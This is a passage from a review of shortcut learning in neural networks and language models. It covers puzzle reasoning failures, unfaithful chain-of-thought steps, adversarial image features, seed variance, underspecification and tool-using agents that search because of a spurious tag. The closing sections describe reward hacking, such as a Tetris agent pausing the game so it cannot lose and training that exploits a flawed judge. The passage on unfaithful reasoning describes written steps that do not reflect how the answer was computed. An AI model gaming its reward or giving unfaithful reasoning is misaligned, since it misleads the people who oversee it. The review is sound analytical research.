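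The distinction can become an excuse, because almost any failure could be blamed on some constraint. Researchers can test whether a constraint is to blame by removing it and checking whether the failure disappears. Gemini succeeded even with 100 pairs when they replaced the impossible River Crossing puzzles with solvable ones, but the failures on the Tower of Hanoi remained after they shortened the answers.

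*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) describes a more informative test of this kind. Two reasoning models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, could write and run programs to solve problems of increasing depth. After a model succeeded at depth 31, the researchers left the working program and its output in the conversation but told the model it could not run any more code. Accuracy was then at most 0.4%, and did not improve when the model had repeated chances to revise its answer. With code, the larger model could often solve a problem in a single run, even at depth 127.

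These models were given a correct procedure and could not carry it out by writing tokens. If the shortcut explanation is a claim about which rule a model has learned, this failure does not support it, because the model may have the right rule available and execute it badly, as a person might when doing long division in their head. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools to test whether models can follow logical steps themselves, which is a reasonable aim but means that the test also measures how well models execute those steps.

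*LEAD* (2026) uses a format that could separate the two kinds of failure. It gives the model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and asks for each move and the position that results. A wrong move means the model has misapplied the strategy. If the move is right but the position is wrong, the model has lost track of the puzzle, and the error gives little evidence about the rule it was following.

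### Steps that the answer does not use

Written steps are useful evidence about a model's rule only if the answer depends on them. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied how this dependence can disappear. They trained small Transformers on problems with a single written step, such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

All results are remainders after division by 97, which is why −1 becomes 96. The researchers corrupted some of the two million training examples by replacing a number in the question or in the written step with a random one, but kept the original answer. To find out whether a trained model used the question or the written step, they ran a swap check on the chain of thought, changing the 18 in the written step to a random number and checking whether the answer changed.

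When the written steps contained few errors, models relied on them. Above a threshold error rate, models ignored the steps and calculated the answer from the question. In one run, the researchers corrupted 1% of the questions and 10% of the written steps. The model first learned to follow the steps, then became uncertain whenever a step and its question disagreed, and finally used only the question.

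In the terms used for image classifiers, the written step was more available, because using it takes one operation instead of two, while the question was more predictive. When the researchers made the questions harder, models began to skip the written steps only when those steps contained more errors. Skipping was not a shortcut in this run, since working from the question gives the right answer, but the written step no longer showed how the model had reached that answer.

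Wang and colleagues then added shortcut features, using remainders after division by 38 and problems of the form (a ± b) × c with a written step d × c. If c is 0, the answer is always 0, and if c is 19, it is either 0 or 19. They also counted c = 2 as a shortcut, although it only guarantees an even answer. They conclude that models skip the written step more often when one of these values appears.

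Their measure does not establish this. If c is 0, replacing d with another number leaves the answer at 0 even for a model that follows every step. If c is 19, the answer stays the same half the time. Across the three shortcut values, such a model would keep its answer in about 52% of cases, compared with about 8% across all values of c. A second measure, which counts correct answers after incorrect steps, has the same flaw, because a wrong d multiplied by 0 still gives the right result. The text also describes the first measure as lower on shortcut problems, probably by mistake, since by its own definition a lower value would mean less skipping. The models may well use these shortcuts, but a fair test would need problems where the cue and the written step lead to different answers. The main experiment avoids the flaw because any change to the written number there changes the correct result.

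### Research mathematics and the rules behind it

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares the collapse on puzzles with reasoning models' later results in mathematics. They reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in one shot.

This refutes the idea that language models have a fixed limit on multi-step reasoning near the level of the 2025 puzzles. An open problem has no published solution to recall, and a proof fails if one essential step is wrong. The collapse at eight disks was specific to certain models under certain conditions.

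The success does not show which rules the models use. A new proof does not rule out path matching, because it can consist of familiar pieces in a new arrangement, as human mathematicians' proofs often do. Solving a problem also does not show how the same model would behave on an easier problem for which it has a shortcut.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found such a case in CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Current reasoning models regularly score above 90% on these questions. Because the program generates new questions, researchers had assumed that memorisation could not explain good scores.

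But the questions contain simple patterns that predict the answers. Many ask whether a treatment increases the chance of an outcome, and comparing the first two probabilities in the text almost always gives the right answer. A random forest, a simple model made of many decision trees, scored 87% using only surface features of the questions. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on 16,000 examples, which raised their scores from between 52% and 64% to above 94%.

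The researchers also deleted the description of which variables affect which. The questions have no definite answer without it, yet the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. As with the sentences that had their nouns removed, this shows that the models can answer from the patterns, but not that they ignore the description when it is present.

A second benchmark, CounterBench, provides stronger evidence. Its design and wording are similar to CLadder's, but Clarke and colleagues report that models with high CLadder scores did no better than chance on it. They conclude that the high scores most likely came from exposure to CLadder questions in training, because copies have been public since 2023. Nobody outside the companies can check this for the commercial models, whose training data are secret.

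## Harder cases for the explanation: adversarial images, random seeds and tool-using agents

The patterns in CLadder apparently stopped working on a very similar benchmark, as one would expect of a shortcut. Networks also rely on some features that keep working on new data and fail only when someone tampers with the input. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered very slightly, usually in a way people can't see, to make a network answer wrongly.

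Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial alterations act on real patterns that predict the label in ordinary photographs. Researchers had often treated the resulting errors as accidents, caused by the huge number of possible images or by quirks of the training sample.

They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each image x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is *robustly useful* if the following average is also positive, where δ is the most damaging alteration within a fixed size limit:

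average of [ minimum over δ of y × f(x + δ) ]

A useful feature that fails this second test is *non-robust*. Suppose certain pixels are brighter in images of frogs than in images of horses, by one hundredth of the full range. That difference helps to tell them apart, but an attacker who may change each pixel by two hundredths can reverse it.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images in which almost nothing else could predict the label. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

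1. Train an ordinary network on the unaltered photographs.
2. Give each training photograph a new label, either at random or by moving to the next class in the list, which turns every dog into a "frog".
3. Alter the photograph slightly so that the network assigns it the new label.
4. Train a new network on the altered photographs with their new labels.
5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

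The alterations were tiny. If spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values in a photograph, the permitted change would move each value by about 0.9% of its range. To a person, the training set looks like a set of mislabelled pictures.

A network trained on the original data scored 95.3% on the ordinary test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. The table gives the scores of the networks trained on altered photographs. For the last column, the researchers altered the photographs using a network trained to resist small changes, so the alterations could add few non-robust features of the new class.

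| New labels | Altered with an ordinary network | Altered with a robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.3% | 25.2% |
| Next class | 43.7% | 5.8% |

The "next class" result is more striking because it works like a cue conflict. Every training image that looks like a dog is labelled "frog", so a network that learned from visible content would classify every dog in the test set as a frog and score close to zero. The faint patterns indicate the correct class instead, and the network relied on them often enough to score 43.7%.

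Ilyas and colleagues also ran something close to the retraining check. They built a training set that mainly contained robust features by adjusting unrelated photographs until a robust network's internal features matched those of the originals. A network trained on this set in the ordinary way scored 85.4% on unaltered photographs and 48.2% under attack with alterations half as large as those above. A network trained on the original photographs scored 95.3% and 4.5%. Removing the non-robust features therefore made the network much less vulnerable to attack but somewhat less accurate on unaltered photographs.

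### Features that generalise

These features pass the data check, and an adversarial alteration is also a kind of swap check, since it changes the faint pattern, leaves the visible object alone and reverses the answer. Calling them shortcuts is still odd. A rule based on grass fails on beach photographs without anyone trying to make it fail, but the faint patterns of a frog are also present in new photographs of frogs, which is why the networks trained on wrong labels did so well.

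Geirhos and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as tests on the worst possible out-of-distribution data for a given model, and they regard adversarial examples as "at least partly" a consequence of shortcut learning. But an attacker with no limits could defeat any feature, for instance by painting over the frog in a photo. The test is interesting because the changes are too small for people to notice, so it depends on a standard taken from human vision. Bell and Wang found four reasons for calling a correlation spurious, and the one that fits best here is that a human would not use it.

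*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes that the features in adversarial images help predict labels in natural data and that people fail to recognise them, perhaps because human eyesight is not sharp enough. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images. They did much better than chance on most of the images, so some of the patterns may be at least partly visible to people.

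Most of the published objections limit the claim rather than overturn it. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit useful features. These examples do not fool other networks, and training on them does not produce a good classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They claim only that useful non-robust features are enough to make a network vulnerable. If different networks learn the same non-robust features, that would also explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on photographs altered with a ResNet-50. The architectures that scored higher on ordinary photographs were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

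Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature includes contrived features that combine a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues concede this but reply that a network trained on such combinations would not have done well on the ordinary test.

The alterations might also add a little visible content from the new class. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh found that this content alone can produce some accuracy when the new labels are random. The 25.2% in the table is consistent with this finding, so the 63.3% probably overstates what the non-robust features contribute. This leakage cannot easily explain the "next class" result, because there the original visible content is much stronger than any leaked content and points to the wrong answer.

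*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause, *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so that features overlap and can interfere with one another. At least part of the weakness would then come from how the network stores features rather than from the photographs, and changing the training data might not be enough to remove it.

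### One hundred runs of the same training

In their conclusion, Geirhos and colleagues write that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution", and that what counts as easy depends on a network's inductive bias. Networks with the same architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser should then learn much the same rule.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested whether copies of BERT fine-tuned with different random seeds generalise in the same way. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times from the same pre-trained weights and with the same settings, changing only the seed, which set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. They then tested every run on HANS, where rules based on word overlap give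 the right answer for half the sentence pairs and the wrong answer for the other half.

| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, lexical overlap gives the right answer | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| HANS, lexical overlap misleads | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – phrase added after the subject | 4% | 41% | 76% |
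| – passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| HANS, subsequence rule misleads | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, constituent rule misleads | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The best and worst runs differed by 1.2 percentage points on MultiNLI but by 66 points on the pairs that swap subject and object, a gap that an i.i.d. test could not have revealed.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can settle in many different local optima, and that chance decides which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) supports this, reporting that among the same 100 models, those that did well on the lexical overlap pairs lie in different basins of the loss from those that did badly. A basin is a region of weights within which one can move from model to model without the loss rising much.

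The word "always" is therefore too strong, at least if "easiest" refers to a single rule. The claim could be defended by saying that the seed also affects which rule is easiest in a particular run, but then nobody could identify the easiest rule without first seeing what the network learned, and the claim would be circular in the same way as the explanation of failures by shortcuts.

The results still support the weaker claim that this kind of training tends to produce models that use the shortcut. Average accuracy was below the 50% expected from random guessing on every kind of misleading pair, though only slightly below it on some, and no run scored more than 4% on the passives. The seed changed how often a run followed word overlap, but all 100 runs followed it to some extent.

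### When the training data do not settle the matter

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues describe this as a general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on an i.i.d. test.

One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the data from this period determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2, so the two versions fit the first weeks equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first version and about 5% in the second.

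D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with what they call a *structural* failure, in which a model needs the misleading cue to get the best possible score on the i.i.d. test. Their example is a skin cancer detector that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The doctor may have known things the photograph does not show, so a model that ignored the ink would lose accuracy on the i.i.d. test. Every training run should then have the same defect. The hospital marks in the pneumonia study fit this description reasonably well. The stars and moons are instead a case of underspecification, because shape and location predict the training labels equally well.

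D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by retraining models with different seeds. In one experiment, they pre-trained a large BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. They also measured how much the pronoun's gender affected each model's choice of a profession, and compared this with the share of women in that profession. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across runs and had almost no relation to accuracy. Both the pre-training seed and the fine-tuning seed mattered. They conclude that shortcut learning is "not enforced by model architectures".

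The image experiment in "Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" gives weaker support to the paper's argument. It used 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The standard deviation of accuracy between copies was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. That is a large relative increase, but pixelation also lowered average accuracy from 75.9% to 19.7%, so all the copies shared nearly all of the loss. Underspecification explains why identically trained networks differ, and those differences were a small part of the failure in this experiment.

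However, changing the random seed samples only some of the models that a training procedure could return. Even if the trained copies behave similarly, training may have missed the same better solution every time, so small differences between them do not rule out underspecification.

Choosing the run with the best ordinary score does not solve the problem. Across D'Amour and colleagues' own 100 runs on MultiNLI, the rank correlation between accuracy on that dataset and accuracy on HANS was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Even on i.i.d. data, the best run may just have been lucky. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller BERT on another sentence-pair task. The 15% of runs that scored highest on the validation data beat the average run on the test data by only 0.09%. The larger BERT's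 validation and test scores were more consistent with each other.

Seed variation also weakens evidence from the retraining check when researchers train only one network before the repair and one after. On the HANS pairs where lexical overlap is misleading, a gain of 20 points could easily be due to the seeds. This objection doesn't apply to the original HANS study, because adding examples to the training data brought BERT close to 100% on every part of the test, far above any of the 100 ordinary runs.

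### Agents that search because of a tag

Language models increasingly work as *agents* that can take actions, such as searching the web, before they answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether such a model could learn to use a tool in response to an irrelevant cue.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model could search the web or run Python code any number of times, and received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The training data consisted of 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 maths problems from the DeepMath collection, for which code can help. The researchers added the same cue to every factual question and left the maths problems unchanged. In separate runs, the cue was a line naming a made-up web index as the source, a tag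 reading "reference", or an instruction to put the final answer between tags.

The researchers tested the model on maths problems with and without the cue. Searching doesn't help with these problems, so the difference in how often the model searched measures the cue's effect. The problems came from DeepMath and from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems not used in training.

| Cue in training | DeepMath, search rate with / without cue | GSM8K, search rate with / without cue |
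|---|---|---|
| Answer instruction | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| Web index | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

The cue had almost no effect on models trained without it, so all three checks support the shortcut explanation. Unlike in the earlier cases, the final answer is often still correct. On GSM8K, the web index cue increased searching by 39.2 percentage points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, so a test that scored only final answers would hardly have detected the shortcut. The answer instruction coincided with a larger drop in accuracy on the same problems, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

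The reverse experiment produced no clear shortcut. Yang and colleagues trained the model on maths problems with added cues that suggest programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, and then tested whether these cues made it run code on factual questions. They found little or no increase beyond what the cues caused without this training. Their explanation is that a model associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. Training raised accuracy on factual questions from about 25% to 55%, but accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 56% and 58%.

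Reward may explain this better than skill does. Searching raised the model's score on factual questions, so training reinforced searching along with whatever accompanied it. Running code brought no comparable gain, so there was little reinforced behaviour for a cue to become linked to. The experiment covered only two tasks and one model, so it cannot show whether reward or skill is the better explanation.

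The cue's meaning also mattered. When the researchers attached the programming cues to the factual questions, searching on maths problems rose by at most 3.5 points, although these cues predicted the need for a search as well as the others had. A model trained on a lot of web text presumably learns to use a tag more readily if the tag already suggests looking something up.

Yang and colleagues trained each model only once, which is a serious limitation given how much BERT's behaviour varied between seeds. The main effect is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is large and appeared with all three search cues. Chance is a greater concern for the threshold they report. The effect on DeepMath was 11.7 points when 80% of the questions with the answer instruction were factual, and zero at 70%. But it was 2.1 points at 50%, where the cue no longer favoured either task, so single runs can evidently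 differ by a few points for reasons unrelated to the cue.

### A penalty for needless searches

The proposed remedy adds a term to the reward:

total reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.5 for every unnecessary tool call

A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges from the question and the tool call whether a competent model could have answered without the tool. A correct answer now scores 1 if the agent made no needless calls, 0.5 if it made one and 0 if it made two.

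With this reward, the search rate on maths problems fell to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue, and accuracy did not drop. Yang and colleagues conclude that the reward separates tool use from the cue. However, they report its effect only on maths problems, where a model that had stopped searching altogether would have produced the same figures. To rule this out, they would need to show that the model still searches when a factual question requires it.

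In training, the cue never appeared on a maths problem, so the penalty never applied to the mistake that the test measures, a needless search on a maths problem with the cue. It could apply only to the few needless searches on maths problems without the cue, and to searches that the judge considered unnecessary for factual questions.

An agent that stores its past experience and consults it later can also pick up a misleading cue after training. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) describes a household agent that retrieves a memory mentioning a microwave and goes to the microwave, whether or not the task calls for it. In one of the paper's tests on household tasks, memory raised a model's accuracy from 51.9% to 76.3%. When the records left out a shared cause of the cue and the right action, memory raised the rate of misguided reasoning from 7.3% to 61.8%. Some increase was inevitable, because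 a model without memory has no misleading entries to retrieve. But an agent that acts on such an entry then stores the result, which may strengthen the false association.

### Misleading cues and badly specified rewards

Geirhos and colleagues also count *reward hacking* as shortcut learning. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the system's designers did not want. Their example is an algorithm that was supposed to play Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it could not lose.

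Pausing resembles the other cases in that the system found an easier way to score well. But it is not a failure to generalise, because pausing avoids losing in every game of Tetris, including games unlike any in training. The fault lies in the score, under which a paused game is an acceptable result.

| | Misleading cue | Badly specified reward |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Finding cows by detecting grass | Pausing Tetris |
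| Score in training | High | High |
| Does the behaviour achieve the goal in training? | Yes | No |
| Score under new conditions | Low | Still high |
| Remedy | Data in which the cue and the goal come apart | A different reward |

More varied data can remove a misleading cue because, once the cue stops working, the existing score already penalises the wrong answers. Geirhos and colleagues describe robots that are trained in simulation, adapt to its details and then do badly in the real world. Varying the simulation's colours, textures and lighting helps a great deal, with no change to the reward. The same variety would not help the Tetris player, because pausing would still be the best move. A better reward would not help the cow classifier, because its score was already correct for every picture it saw.

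The tool-using agent has both problems. The cue determined when it searched needlessly, and the reward, which didn't take tool calls into account, did little to discourage those searches. Using the answer instruction equally often with both kinds of question nearly removed the effect without any change to the reward, but other cues could still take its place. A penalty for needless calls could discourage them whatever the cue, but only as reliably as the judge, GPT-5 Nano, recognises them. If it misjudges some kind of call, the reward will again be badly specified, and training will favour exploiting the error.

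Ordinary classification can have the same fault when the labels record the wrong thing. Amazon's hiring tool, another of Geirhos and colleagues' examples, learned from past hiring decisions and favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges. Even a tool that could not infer gender would have learned to predict whom the company used to hire rather than who would do the job well.
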